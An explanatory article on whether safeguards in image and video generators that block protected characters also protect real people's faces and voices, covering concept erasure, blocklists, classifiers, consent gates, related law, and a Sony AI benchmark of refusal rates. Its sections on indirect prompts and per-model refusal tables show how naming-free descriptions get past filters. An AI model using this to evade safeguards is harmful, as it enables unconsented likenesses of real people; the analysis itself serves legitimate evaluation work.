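# Do safeguards for protected characters also protect real people's faces and voices?

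## What are these safeguards, and what would it mean for one to transfer?

Image and video generators are AI systems that turn a written request, sometimes with a photograph attached, into a picture or a clip. They learn from very large collections of captioned images and video, which include many famous characters and people. The companies that run generators add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a generator from producing a given kind of content. Some safeguards concern protected characters, which are fictional characters, such as Wonder Woman, whose design belongs to a rights holder. Others concern likeness, the features (mainly face and voice) by which people recognise a real person. A third kind concerns fabricated acts, in which a real person appears to do something that never happened, such as rob a shop.

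A system that refuses a request for Wonder Woman on a rooftop won't necessarily refuse one for a well-known actor, though the user has no right to either. A case from February 2026 gives some reason to doubt that the safeguard would transfer. Gemini, Google's assistant, had begun to refuse Disney characters, citing "concerns from third-party content providers". Android Authority's *Good luck using Nano Banana to fake your Disney vacation* reports that Gemini refused both open and subtler requests for Disney properties but generated Shrek, who belongs to DreamWorks and NBCUniversal. A safeguard that covers only one studio's characters is unlikely to protect an actor.

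### One request, stage by stage

A composite of several companies' systems has nine stages, some of which run long before the user types anything. We can test whether the safeguards transfer by taking a system that already blocks Wonder Woman and sending it the name of the actor who plays her.

The first stage is the training data, where a developer can remove pictures so that the model never learns the subject. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) breaks such a filter into four choices: which concepts to remove, how to define each one, how to detect it, and which components to include in the model that the developer then trains from scratch. A filter for Wonder Woman might remove some photographs of actors who have played her, but it would leave everyone else in. To cover actors, the developer would have to list them, find their faces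 throughout the collection and train the model again. A blunter option is to remove every picture of a person, but researchers who tried it could not get their model to draw people at all, even in harmless pictures.

Companies' disclosures about this stage mostly concern material other than characters and celebrities. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which is old but unusually detailed, describes removing graphic sexual and violent images and some hate symbols. *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), from the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, lists nude and pornographic material and known child abuse imagery. Neither company names characters or celebrities among its targets.

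Concept erasure comes next. Here the developer changes a trained model's weights, the numbers that training has set, so that the model can no longer render a given concept. Most generators start from random noise and remove it in small steps, with the prompt steering each step. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPSD-Erase*, define erasure in terms of one such step. Let $x$ be the half-finished image, $c_1$ the prompt for the unwanted concept, and $c_2$ a safe prompt that the developer would rather have the model follow. Erasure succeeds when

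$$\mu_{\text{edited}}(x, c_1) \approx \mu_{\text{original}}(x, c_2)$$

where $\mu$ is the image after the next step. Given a request for Wonder Woman, the edited model takes the step that the original would have taken for, say, a woman in a plain grey suit. Zheng and colleagues want this to hold for the half-finished images that the edited model itself produces on its way to a picture, because a model trained only on other images can drift off course. They add a second condition: for a prompt that does not request the erased concept, the edited model should take the same step as the original.

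An actor's name is such a prompt, so a good erasure of Wonder Woman is meant to leave the actor unchanged, and any effect on the actor counts as damage. To erase the actor as well, the developer supplies a new pair of prompts, adds examples of what should stay unchanged, and trains again. Earlier researchers have already erased identities, as well as artistic styles and classes of object, according to Zheng and colleagues. Erasure also remains in place when the weights are published, whereas anyone who downloads a model can remove the filters around it.

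The system next checks the actor's name against its blocklist of names and words that cause a refusal. This check compares only strings of letters. Extending it means adding more names, including nicknames and alternate spellings, and having someone keep the list current. After an early trial of DALL·E 3, OpenAI expanded its blocklist for specific public figures. It also planned a separate blocklist for the names of living artists.

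The next safeguard is the prompt classifier, a model that assesses the meaning of a request before anything reaches the generator. Traditional classifiers learn from labelled examples, so a new category needs new examples. A guard model is instead a language model, or one that also handles images, that checks content against a written policy. In principle, an operator can extend it by adding a paragraph to the policy. OpenAI seems to be moving toward guard models. *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), from April, describes text classifiers that screen requests before generation. In *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September, a large language model does this screening. Both systems also use a "safety reasoning model" to check the text, any uploaded image and the finished picture.

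If protection for one category extends to another anywhere, a guard model is a likely place. A policy against "famous figures that the user has no right to depict" would cover both Wonder Woman and the actor who plays her, although the model would still need a way to recognise each of them. In practice, companies have also tuned such models by topic. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), which covers the company's first public video generator, describes customising a GPT model for "some specific topics", including third-party content and deceptive content. Each check could consider the text, uploads and output together, so it could catch harmful combinations of parts that looked harmless alone.

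Some systems then rewrite the prompt. OpenAI had ChatGPT remove the names of public figures and describe branded objects generically before passing a request to DALL·E 3. In one published example, LeBron James, riding as a jockey, became "a professional basketball player". In another, a request for Nelson Mandela in a Black Panther suit was rewritten to describe Mandela as an elderly politician but kept the Black Panther suit. The same rewriting step had treated the real person and the protected character differently. One example from an early version proves little about the whole system, but it shows that a rewriter needs instructions for each category it should handle.

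A model can refuse during generation if it has been trained to decline. For its Gemini image models, Google distinguishes this kind of refusal from a block by a separate filter, and the two produce different status codes. Extending a learned refusal to new cases requires more training. A model can also draw a person whom nobody named. Early versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced public figures from prompts that contained no name, which is partly why OpenAI added a check on finished images.

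That check is an output classifier, a model that assesses the finished image, video or sound before the user receives it. For a picture, it works from the pixels, so the prompt's wording no longer matters, but people have to train it on examples of what to look for. OpenAI describes one it built for sexual content, in which a general-purpose image encoder turns each picture into numbers and a small added model turns those numbers into a safety score. The hard part was labelling the training pictures. OpenAI first labelled them by whether their prompts looked unsafe, then found that unsafe prompts could still produce safe pictures. It cleaned the labels, and it also assembled 100,000 sexual and 100,000 innocent images to make composites in which only a small patch was sexual. The same encoder could work just as well in a classifier for superheroes or for actors, but either would need new labelled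 pictures.

If the user attaches a photograph, the system also checks it before generating anything. OpenAI's developer guide for its video model lists separate rules: the system rejects copyrighted characters, does not generate real people, blocks uploaded characters that show a human likeness by default, and rejects input images containing human faces. The last rule requires only a face detector, which doesn't have to identify the person. It would block a snapshot of the actor or a film still of an actor dressed as Wonder Woman, but not a page from the comic. So a safeguard for likeness may protect some characters by accident, although people usually ask about transfer in the other direction.

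The last safeguard, the consent gate, checks for permission and allows a person's likeness only after that person has agreed. At launch, Sora 2, the successor to OpenAI's first video generator, blocked real people except users who had opted in through a feature first named "cameo", according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). Those users decided who could use their likeness and could withdraw access at any time, according to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025). By March 2026, the company also let users animate photographs of family and friends. Uploaders must attest that they have the consent of everyone in the picture, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), but this is a weaker kind of permission because it rests on the uploader's word.

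Sora has been unavailable since April 26, 2026, but other products still use consent gates. Google's *Create, use & manage your avatar* explains that users record their own face and voice to appear in AI videos. In its video editor Vids, Google ties each such avatar to one account and restricts it to the account holder's likeness. An operator can extend such a gate to another person only if that person takes part and agrees. A fictional character such as Wonder Woman cannot consent, so the nearest equivalent is a licence from the character's owner. Android Authority reported that Disney signed such a licence with OpenAI in December 2025, covering more than 250 characters.

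### What companies disclose

The best public evidence that companies handle these categories separately is a table of error codes in Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*. It lists the codes developers may see when a filter blocks a prompt or a finished image in Imagen, Google's image generator. "Celebrity" has one code for prompts and another for images, as does "Third-party content", which presumably covers protected characters. Google uses the same split for its video model, Veo, where it can also put a developer's project on an allowlist for generating prominent people. The separate codes mean that Google classifies a blocked actor and a blocked character differently, but they don't prove that it uses separate models to detect them.

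The descriptions give little detail, though. For celebrities, Google specifies a "photorealistic representation". For third-party content, it says only "Guardrails related to third-party content." The corresponding table for Google's Gemini image models has a celebrity row but no third-party row, even though the Gemini app was refusing Disney characters by February 2026. The app may have a filter that the developer service lacks, or the table may be incomplete.

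Other documents give even less detail. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, a report from Sony AI, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) note that only one of the five safeguards OpenAI listed for DALL·E 3, prompt rewriting, explicitly mentions intellectual property. They conclude from this partial information that developers may use anything from blocklists and prompt classifiers to output classifiers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), for a video model published in May 2026, describes the filtering as "advanced production filters" and doesn't list what they filter. OpenAI's September 2026 card has no category for copyrighted characters. It puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" under "Other", together with religious satire and jailbreak attempts (requests worded to get around the safeguards), so outsiders can't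 work out a figure for fabricated acts alone.

### Three meanings of "transfer"

A much simpler hypothetical system has only one safeguard, a blocklist with the names of 300 superheroes. A user asks for Wonder Woman and gets a refusal, then asks for the actor by name and gets a picture. This system shows no transfer of coverage, the sense of transfer in which a safeguard built for one category also blocks another with no work done for the second.

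The operator spends an afternoon adding the names of 300 actors to the list. The software is the same, but it now blocks a request that names a listed actor as reliably as one that names Wonder Woman. This is transfer of method, where a technique that works for one category works as well when someone rebuilds it for another. A person who says that character safeguards "work for real people too" could mean that the existing safeguard already covers real people, or that it would cover them once rebuilt. Rebuilding a name list takes an afternoon of typing, while rebuilding an output classifier requires a new set of labelled pictures.

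Another user leaves out both names, describing the superhero's costume in one request and the actor's appearance and career in the other. These are indirect prompts, which describe a subject without naming it. Neither contains a string on either list, so the user gets both pictures. The two categories share a weakness because the same change to a request defeats the safeguards of both.

One of the three answers can change without the others. Suppose two output classifiers replace the lists, one for drawings of superheroes and one for photorealistic faces of actors, much as Google words its celebrity category. Users can no longer get around either safeguard by leaving out the name, because the classifiers check only the image. But a cartoon of the actor falls outside what the face classifier covers, while the superhero classifier is designed to catch a cartoon of Wonder Woman. The same method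 is used for both categories, but they don't share this weakness. It's a separate question whether the face classifier would be as accurate as the superhero one, and real faces bring their own difficulties.

A blocklist of names can also prevent some fabricated acts. If a user asks for a listed actor robbing a bank, the system refuses because of the name, without needing a safeguard specific to crimes. Protection has transferred from likeness to fabricated acts, but only for the 300 people on the list; a local shopkeeper shown in the same robbery has none. If the actor then joins through a consent gate and the operator unblocks the name, the system also allows the robbery scene unless another stage judges what the person is doing. Sora's designers evidently saw this problem, since OpenAI offered people an optional stricter setting that limited, among other things, videos putting them in embarrassing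 situations.

Each meaning needs its own test. To test coverage, a researcher builds a safeguard for characters and, without changing it, measures how many more requests for real people the generator blocks with it than without it. To test method, the researcher builds a version of the safeguard for each category, with similar effort, and compares how well the two work. To test for a shared weakness, the researcher checks whether the same change to the requests lowers protection in both categories. Only the last test is easy to run on a commercial system from outside. If such a system refuses both Wonder Woman and the actor who plays her, a tester cannot tell from the refusals alone whether one safeguard covered both or the company built two.

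## Why is a real face harder to protect than a cartoon character?

Wonder Woman has a tiara, a red and gold bodice and white stars on a blue background, and her artists have mostly kept to that costume since the 1940s. An output classifier for her can learn those colours and shapes and ignore the face, which varies from one artist to the next. If a user asks for an image of the actor who plays her in a raincoat, the classifier has no costume to detect. So a safeguard that checks images for characters probably does little to protect real people.

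A system that recognises people has to use differences that the costume classifier can ignore, such as eye spacing and jawline. The usual method is a neural network that turns each face into a list of numbers, trained to give similar lists for photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for different people. To check a generated face, the system compares its list with one from a reference photograph and declares a match if the distance between them is below a threshold. A strict threshold misses the right person in profile or ten years older, but loosening it makes the system flag strangers.

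The differences between real faces are hard to put into words. One sentence about her costume is enough to identify Wonder Woman, but "dark hair, brown eyes, high cheekbones" fits millions of women. Unless the user mentions a person's name, career or famous roles, a prompt classifier has little information to identify them by.

The length of the list matters too. Suppose that a face matcher confuses two different people once in every million comparisons, and that its errors are independent. If its list holds $N$ people, the chance that it wrongly blocks a picture of somebody who isn't on the list is

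$$P = 1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^N$$

If a face-matching system makes one false match per million comparisons, checking a picture against a list of 300 actors has about a 0.03% chance of producing a false match, or one picture in 3,300. With a million people on the list, the chance is 63%. A list of everyone alive would produce roughly 8,000 wrong matches for every face. Real error rates depend on the system and the photograph, but at any fixed error rate a longer list produces more false alarms. The operator would also need a reference photograph of each person, so it would have to request photographs from people who want to keep their faces out of AI systems.

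Some characters are hard to protect too. Some wear ordinary clothes, and a user can ask for a design that is close to a famous one without copying it. An independent artist's character may not be on any company's blocklist. The difference in difficulty is greatest between a famous superhero and an unknown private person. A film star is somewhere in between, because a company can block the star's name and easily find reference photographs.

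Even a perfect face matcher couldn't detect consent. A teenager could make a clip of himself falling off a skateboard, and a classmate could make an identical clip to mock him. A character's licence doesn't show in the file either, but the operator can record it once and apply it to every user. A person may consent to one user's request and refuse another's, or consent today and withdraw next month, so the operator has to know who is asking. Sora 2's designers therefore set different consent rules for people and characters.

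### Some hard cases

A picture of an actor in a superhero's costume contains two protected subjects, the character and the actor. A character classifier may block the picture because of the costume, which protects the actor by accident, but it no longer does so if the user swaps the costume for a plain dress. The same classifier may also block a private person's photograph of a friend at a fancy-dress party. The studio can license the character, but that licence doesn't include the actor's agreement to appear in a new scene unless the actor's contract provides for it.

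An artist who caricatures a politician deliberately changes the facial measurements that a face matcher relies on. Viewers recognise the politician at once, but a matcher trained on photographs may not. This may not matter much, since lawmakers, like Google with its celebrity filter, have mostly targeted realistic fakes. Denmark's proposed law on imitations of people, for instance, exempts caricature, satire and parody.

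Realistic satire is a harder case. Someone turned a photograph from the profile of Zenia Stampe, Denmark's culture minister, into a video in which she seemed to speak. She told the news agency Ritzau that she considered such a clip a serious violation even if it was labelled as satire or appeared on a satirical site (B.T., *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer*, 2026). She expects the courts to decide when satire is only an excuse. A generator's filter has to block or allow a clip before anyone publishes it, with no information about where it will appear or how it will be labelled.

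The Danish exception doesn't protect all satire either. It stops applying when the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Justitia, a Danish legal think tank, worried that this could leave satirists unsure of the rules, because Danish law doesn't clearly define "misinformation". Folketinget, the Danish parliament, put this concern to the minister in a written question, *Spørgsmål 29*. Companies that copied the rule into a guard model's policy would have the same problem with the word.

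A model can accidentally generate a face that resembles a real person's. If that person is a public figure, an output classifier may catch it. But if a user requests a tired nurse on a night bus, the face might happen to resemble a real nurse in Leeds. Her colleagues might recognise her, but neither the user nor the company has any reason to suspect that she exists. An accidental Wonder Woman is much easier to catch because her design is already on the list of protected characters.

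Resemblance alone can cause a dispute. According to The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026), OpenAI released an assistant voice that sounded much like Scarlett Johansson's after she had declined to provide hers, and withdrew it when her lawyers contacted the company.

A dead celebrity's face is as easy to match as a living one's, but the person can no longer consent. OpenAI at first allowed Sora users to depict dead public figures. Rosenberg describes in *Forgiveness Before Permission* how users then flooded the service with disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr. OpenAI, together with King's estate, responded by letting a dead person's representatives ask the company to stop the use of that person's likeness. Like a protected character, a dead celebrity has a known representative and a place on a manageable list, so techniques built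 for characters may transfer more easily to King than to a living stranger.

A list of protected people is least useful for a private person in an uploaded photograph. If someone uploads a holiday picture of a former partner, the generator can copy her face from the picture even if her face was not in its training data. Her name is not on any blocklist, and a celebrity classifier has no reference photograph of her. The operator can accept the uploader's word that she agreed, or it can refuse every upload that contains a face, which would also stop a man from animating his grandparents' wedding portrait.

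### What the law protects

Copyright gives the owner of an original work control over copying, and in the United States it can also cover a sufficiently distinctive character. Trademark protects names and symbols that buyers use to identify who made a product. Wonder Woman's owner can use both against a company that sells copies of her, without having to prove that any picture was false or humiliating.

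Nobody has copyright in a face, because a face isn't a work someone created. The copyright in a photograph of it usually belongs to the photographer. Rosenberg suggests that the right of publicity may suit individuals better than copyright. In *Is This Real?*, the law firm Wiley describes this right as protection against unauthorised commercial use of a person's name, likeness, voice or other identifying attributes. The limit to commercial use leaves a gap, since a cruel video may sell nothing. Privacy law can cover some intrusions, and defamation law covers false statements that damage a reputation, which matters most when someone is falsely portrayed as having committed a crime.

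Some people have tried to protect their identities with the laws that protect characters. World IP Review's *Denmark targets AI deepfakes with landmark personality rights bill* (2026) links to its report that Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, is turning to trademark law to fight misuse of her identity. Experts in that report warned that a trademark may offer only narrow protection.

Most US states recognise some right of publicity. Eight have also passed laws specifically on AI-generated replicas of a voice or likeness, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). Some of these laws mainly concern performers or the dead, while others protect any identifiable person. One of them, Tennessee's ELVIS Act, is in force and gives people rights in their name, image, likeness and voice.

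The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act is also in force, but it covers only intimate images that someone publishes without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid notice, according to *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) by IP Helpdesk, a European Commission advice service. The Act does not cover a clip of a clothed actor robbing a shop or a rival's fake advertisement. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let people sue over sexually explicit deepfakes, passed the Senate on January 13, 2026, but the House has not voted on it, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026).

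The NO FAKES Act, a broader proposal, is still a bill. Legislators reintroduced it on May 20, 2026, the fourth version in about three years. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, and it then went to the full Senate, according to Donaldson's *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (2026). The bill would give everyone, famous or not, a property right in their voice and visual likeness. Anyone who produced or distributed an unauthorised replica could be liable, with exclusions for news reporting, parody and criticism. The ELVIS Act would remain in force because the bill spares rights that existed in state law by January 2, 2025.

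The *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a bill, covers only digital replicas that are "highly realistic" and "readily identifiable" as a particular individual. Most caricatures would not be realistic enough to qualify, so they would not need the parody exclusion. But the nurse's colleagues might well find her readily identifiable.

Like US copyright law, the bill relies on notice and takedown. The person depicted sends a notice and the platform removes the clip. Whoever posted it can then object in a signed, notarized statement, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). A platform that chooses to restore the clip must wait at least 14 days, and must take it down again if the complainant sues. If found liable, platforms that follow the rules would face at most $25,000 per work, and others up to $750,000, according to *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*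 (2026), a summary by the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade group. The summary adds that compliant platforms must use digital fingerprints to stop people from posting the same material again.

But a digital fingerprint identifies a piece of material, not a face. The bill's definition requires that it be "effectively certain" not to confuse one piece of material with another. Fingerprinting therefore works well against copies of a clip that somebody has already reported. If a user generates a new clip of the same person, it will have a new fingerprint, and the person may have to complain again.

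Denmark also has a bill, which would ban people from sharing realistic imitations of anyone's appearance or voice without consent and protect performers against imitations of their performances. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) traces the bill to a broad political agreement in June 2025. A draft that the government sent to the European Commission gave July 1, 2026 as the starting date, but Stampe introduced the bill only on October 8 and hopes it will apply from the new year.

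British actors are still asking for something similar. On November 30, 2026, the performers' union Equity released an open letter to the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, signed by Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and Olivia Colman, among others. They want "personality rights" that cover voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness, for politicians and the public as well as performers. Equity says more than 5,000 members signed, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026), but Bryant's *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government* (2026) puts the number of signatories above 6,000.

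People in Britain have no general right over their own image, but they can already sue over false endorsements and defamation, and data protection law covers some uses of a face. The letter's claim that "there are no protections in place" therefore goes too far. By mid-2026 the government was considering a new right over digital likeness, according to the law firm CMS (2026).

### Separate claimants, and the case for one rule

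These laws require companies to satisfy different people. In February 2026, users of Seedance 2.0, a video generator from TikTok's owner ByteDance, posted videos of fights between cartoon heroes and between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt. IP Helpdesk's *Seedance 2.0 sparks a backlash in the film studio industry* (2026) reports that Disney sent a legal demand over Marvel and Star Wars. Sony Pictures joined other studios in asking ByteDance to remove their property from the training data and build in controls. Performers raised concerns about the use of their likenesses. Disney could complain about the use of its characters but had no obvious standing to complain on Cruise's behalf.

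When a studio complains, a company can build a filter for the studio's catalogue and demonstrate the result. No such catalogue exists for people's likenesses, and the newer laws and bills mostly help people after somebody has published a fake. The cheapest response is probably to block requests for famous people, ask for consent from users who want their likeness used, and give everyone else a complaint form. This is an inference from companies' incentives, since they rarely explain their choices. Google's separate error codes for celebrities and third-party content are consistent with it, but they could also reflect engineering convenience.

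There is still a good case for a common rule, such as one that bars a generator from depicting an identifiable person or protected character without the rights holder's consent. To depict an actor in costume as a protected character, the operator would then need permission from both the actor and the studio. Private people would get the same default as stars, and a company couldn't comply by protecting only the category whose owners have the most legal resources. A guard model could apply the rule from a single policy, with exceptions for satire and news.

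Such a rule might attract wide support. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) lists Disney, the Motion Picture Association, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and OpenAI among the backers of the NO FAKES Act, a likeness bill that borrows its takedown process from copyright. The bill therefore has support from character owners, performers and a developer of generators. But they haven't endorsed a common rule for what a generator may produce, and a company can support a takedown law without wanting stricter filters.

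The legal scholar Bernt Hugenholtz has criticised the Danish government's plan to protect likeness through the Copyright Act, calling it the right idea in the wrong legal framework. A parliamentary question published by Folketinget (2025) took up his criticism and described an apparent paradox: copyright traditionally helps people share and exploit creative work through licences and payment, while the Danish proposal is meant to stop sharing. A studio may be happy to see Wonder Woman everywhere if it gets paid, but someone whose former partner has put her in a fake video probably wants the video gone rather than a fee.

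A common rule would also determine only whose permission a company needs. The company would still have to recognise the person or character, and a detector built to recognise costumes won't identify the former partner's face.

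## Do commercial image models refuse characters and celebrities alike?

Some commercial image models refuse to generate both characters and celebrities, but usually only when the user names them. The best evidence comes from Hoag and colleagues at Sony AI, who sent the same set of prompts to fourteen image models in March 2026. They published the results in July, with separate figures for characters, celebrities and logos.

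### What Sony AI measured

The prompts cover 201 subjects: 46 celebrities, 38 comic superheroes and villains, 43 other comic and cartoon characters, 35 video game characters and 39 commercial logos. Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, generated the names, including some less famous ones, and people then reviewed the list. None of the subjects is a private person, so the benchmark doesn't test the harder task of protecting private people's likenesses.

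Each subject has nine prompts, for a total of 1,809. One is a fixed phrase with the subject's name, category and origin. Two more add a description of up to 60 words, to test whether the extra detail makes a filter less likely to catch the name. The other six are indirect prompts: two descriptions of about 30 words, two of about 60, and two lists of up to 50 keywords. Llama wrote these under instructions to leave out the name and any alias, and the researchers' software discarded attempts that included one.

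The researchers ran the three open-weight models on their own machines. They accessed the other eleven, which are commercial models from Stability AI, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Runway, through the companies' APIs.

A prompt can end in a refusal, in a picture with a recognisable subject, or in a picture without one. For prompt $i$ out of $N$, let $B_i$ be 1 if the system refuses and 0 otherwise. Let $D_i$ be 1 if the system returns a picture with a recognisable subject and 0 otherwise. The refusal rate $R$ and the occurrence rate $G$ are then

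$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} B_i \qquad\qquad G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i$$

Both rates divide by all the prompts, including the refused ones. A low occurrence rate can therefore mean that the system refuses a lot, or that it answers with pictures that don't look like the subject. Dividing by the share of prompts that the system answered separates the two:

$$Q = \frac{G}{1-R}$$

Hoag and colleagues don't report $Q$, which we'll call the rendering rate, but we can calculate it from their figures. Suppose one system refuses 40 prompts out of 100 and draws the subject in 30 of the other 60. A second system refuses nothing and draws the subject 30 times out of 100. Both have an occurrence rate of 30%, but the first has a rendering rate of 50% and the second only 30%. The first system is better at drawing the subject, but its safeguard often stops it.

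The researchers used Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, to detect whether each picture had a recognisable subject. They did not give it the prompt, and it could answer yes for any character, celebrity or logo, even one not requested in the prompt. They first tested it on 14,809 pictures that people had labelled. It was right for 68% of them and had an F1 score of 0.71. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of yes answers that are right) with recall (the share of recognisable subjects that the model detects).

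Those two scores imply that the detector found about 86% of the subjects but also answered yes for nearly half of the pictures labelled as having none. A detector that always answered yes would have had an F1 score of 0.63. However, the test may have been too harsh, because the labels recorded whether a picture contained one particular subject, and the detector may have been marked wrong for correctly spotting a different one.

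Sony could gain if other companies' safeguards look weak. It owns film, music and games businesses, and Aloy, one of the video game characters in the benchmark, comes from a Sony series. *How to Evaluate and Mitigate IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with Sony AI researchers among its authors, lists Sony with Marvel and Nintendo as owners of characters that generators imitate. According to Hypebeast's *Sony AI Unveils "Protective AI" to Block Ghibli-Style Copies*, Sony AI is also developing a tool to stop models from imitating existing works. These interests are a reason for some caution about the overall rates, but Sony has no obvious motive to skew the comparison between superheroes and actors.

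### When the user gives a name

Two Amazon models, Titan Image G2 and Nova Canvas, and Runway's Gen-4 Image each refused about 80% of the prompts that named a subject. Most of the prompts they accepted were for logos. They refused nearly all prompts for characters and celebrities, and adding a long description to the name did not lower the refusal rate. So when the user gives a name, these two companies' models treat characters like Superman and celebrities like Julia Roberts alike.

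The other eight commercial models refused far less. Stability AI's three refused about 1% of all prompts. Google's Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 refused more than 5% of prompts in only one category, superheroes. A third of the celebrity prompts contain a name, so refusing every named celebrity would have meant refusing at least 33% of that category. The Imagen models refused at most 5% of it, so they must have accepted most requests for named celebrities, despite Google's celebrity filter. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 refused logo prompts most often, at 24%.

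The companies' documents suggest that the near-total refusals at Amazon and Runway come from separate safeguards for characters and celebrities. *Amazon Nova Canvas* (2025), a description of the model by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lists a safeguard against pictures of public figures under "Safety" and gives disinformation as the reason. It lists guardrails against violating other people's rights under "Intellectual Property". AWS's *Amazon Titan Image Generator* also describes a public-figure safeguard, meant to stop requests such as replacing a face in a picture with Tom Cruise's.

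Runway goes further and lets developers make its service less strict about recognisable public figures. Its *Content Moderation System* describes this setting but mentions none for characters. With the setting on, the service would presumably produce more pictures of actors but still block Wonder Woman.

The direct prompts gave each subject's category along with the name, which Hoag and colleagues acknowledge may have raised the refusal rates. A request for the actor Daniel Craig, for example, included the words "real-life celebrity", and a prompt classifier could use that label even if it didn't recognise his name. This could also help explain why the models refused very famous subjects only about 1.2 times as often as less famous ones. A short blocklist would produce a larger gap, because it would mainly cover the very famous. The label can't have been enough by itself, though, because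 Craig's keyword list also contained it, without his name, and Nova Canvas refused only 4% of the celebrity keyword lists.

### When the user gives only a description

A blocklist can't catch an indirect prompt, so any refusal must come from another safeguard. With indirect prompts, the models no longer treat characters and celebrities alike. The table gives the rates for 60-word descriptions, with rendering rates calculated from the other columns. FLUX.1-dev, an open model, refused nothing, so it suggests what happens without a filter.

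| Model | Refusal rate, superheroes | Refusal rate, celebrities | Occurrence rate, superheroes | Occurrence rate, celebrities | Rendering rate, superheroes | Rendering rate, celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan Image G2 | 66% | 39% | 17% | 5% | 50% | 8% |
| Nova Canvas | 40% | 1% | 14% | 2% | 23% | 2% |
| GPT Image 1 | 37% | 7% | 29% | 15% | 46% | 16% |
| DALL·E 3 | 22% | 7% | 39% | 2% | 50% | 2% |
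| Gen-4 Image | 18% | 0% | 43% | 2% | 52% | 2% |
| Nano Banana | 12% | 34% | 52% | 8% | 59% | 12% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0% | 0% | 59% | 4% | 59% | 4% |

Three of these models showed similar gaps on the keyword lists. OpenAI's GPT Image 1 refused 40% of the keyword-list prompts for superheroes and 2% of those for celebrities. Nova Canvas refused 32% and 4%, and Gen-4 Image 18% and 2%. Each type of indirect prompt includes 76 prompts for superheroes and 92 for celebrities, so one prompt changes a refusal rate by about one percentage point. The gap between 37% and 7% is much too large to be chance, but a gap between 0% and 2% is only a couple of prompts.

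Some of the celebrity refusals may be unrelated to celebrities. In AWS's own tests, Nova Canvas wrongly refused 1.9% of harmless prompts. It refused prompts that described a celebrity without the name at about the same rate, between 1% and 4%.

Titan refused more prompts describing celebrities than Nova Canvas did, at rates between 18% and 39% depending on the type of prompt. But AWS found that Titan's filters also blocked 8% of harmless requests for pictures of people, a higher rate than Nova Canvas's.

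OpenAI's low refusal rates for celebrities partly reflect a choice. Its earlier models refused to draw celebrities, but its 2025 image tool allowed realistic pictures of public figures, who could supposedly opt out, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). GPT Image 1 is the developer version of that tool. A low refusal rate is a poor measure of how well a filter recognises faces if the company has decided to allow most of them.

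The superhero figures may also include prompts blocked for reasons other than character protection. The developer services return the same general code for blocked content, whether the problem is a protected character, violence or nudity. Superhero descriptions often mention armour, warriors and tight costumes, so some may have set off a filter for violence or sexual content. Hoag and colleagues found nothing overtly explicit in their prompts and doubt this happened, but they say they can't rule it out.

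Superheroes also stand out among characters. Given 60-word descriptions, GPT Image 1 refused 13% for other comic and cartoon characters, 9% for video game characters and 7% for celebrities. Its safeguard evidently covers superheroes fairly well and everyone else, fictional or real, poorly. If a safeguard for superheroes barely extends to video game characters, there is even less reason to expect it to extend to actors. Nova Canvas does treat fictional characters differently from real people, refusing 23% of the descriptions for comic and cartoon characters and 29% for video game characters, but only 1% for celebrities.

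Nano Banana, one of Google's Gemini image models, showed the opposite pattern. It refused 39% of the short celebrity descriptions and 34% of the long ones, but only 12% of the long superhero descriptions. These refusals are weak evidence of a good likeness safeguard, because the model refused only 4% of celebrity keyword lists, and those lists produced a recognisable subject in 16% of cases, more often than either kind of description did. A filter that recognised celebrities in finished pictures should have stopped many of those images too.

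Some of Nano Banana's "refusals" may have been text replies to prompts that didn't clearly ask for an image. The model had no specific code for blocked content, so Hoag and colleagues counted an "unknown" error as a refusal, after finding by hand that it appeared for prompts that other models refused. Google Cloud's *Gemini image generation limitations* warns that the model may return only text if a prompt is ambiguous, and advises users to ask clearly for images. Craig's short description states what an actor looks like but doesn't ask for a picture. According to Google, Gemini image models usually decline unsafe prompts in text too, so both kinds of reply may have produced the same error code. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why superhero descriptions, which have a similar form, caused less trouble.

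### Refusing a picture and failing to draw one

A count of celebrity pictures can mislead, as two galleries in Hoag and colleagues' paper show. The galleries cover four prompts for Wonder Woman and four for Daniel Craig, each given to all fourteen models, which makes 56 attempts per subject. The models refused Wonder Woman 15 times and drew her recognisably 40 times, and the detector recognised nobody in the one remaining picture. They refused Craig only 7 times but drew him recognisably just 19 times. The other 30 pictures had no recognisable subject.

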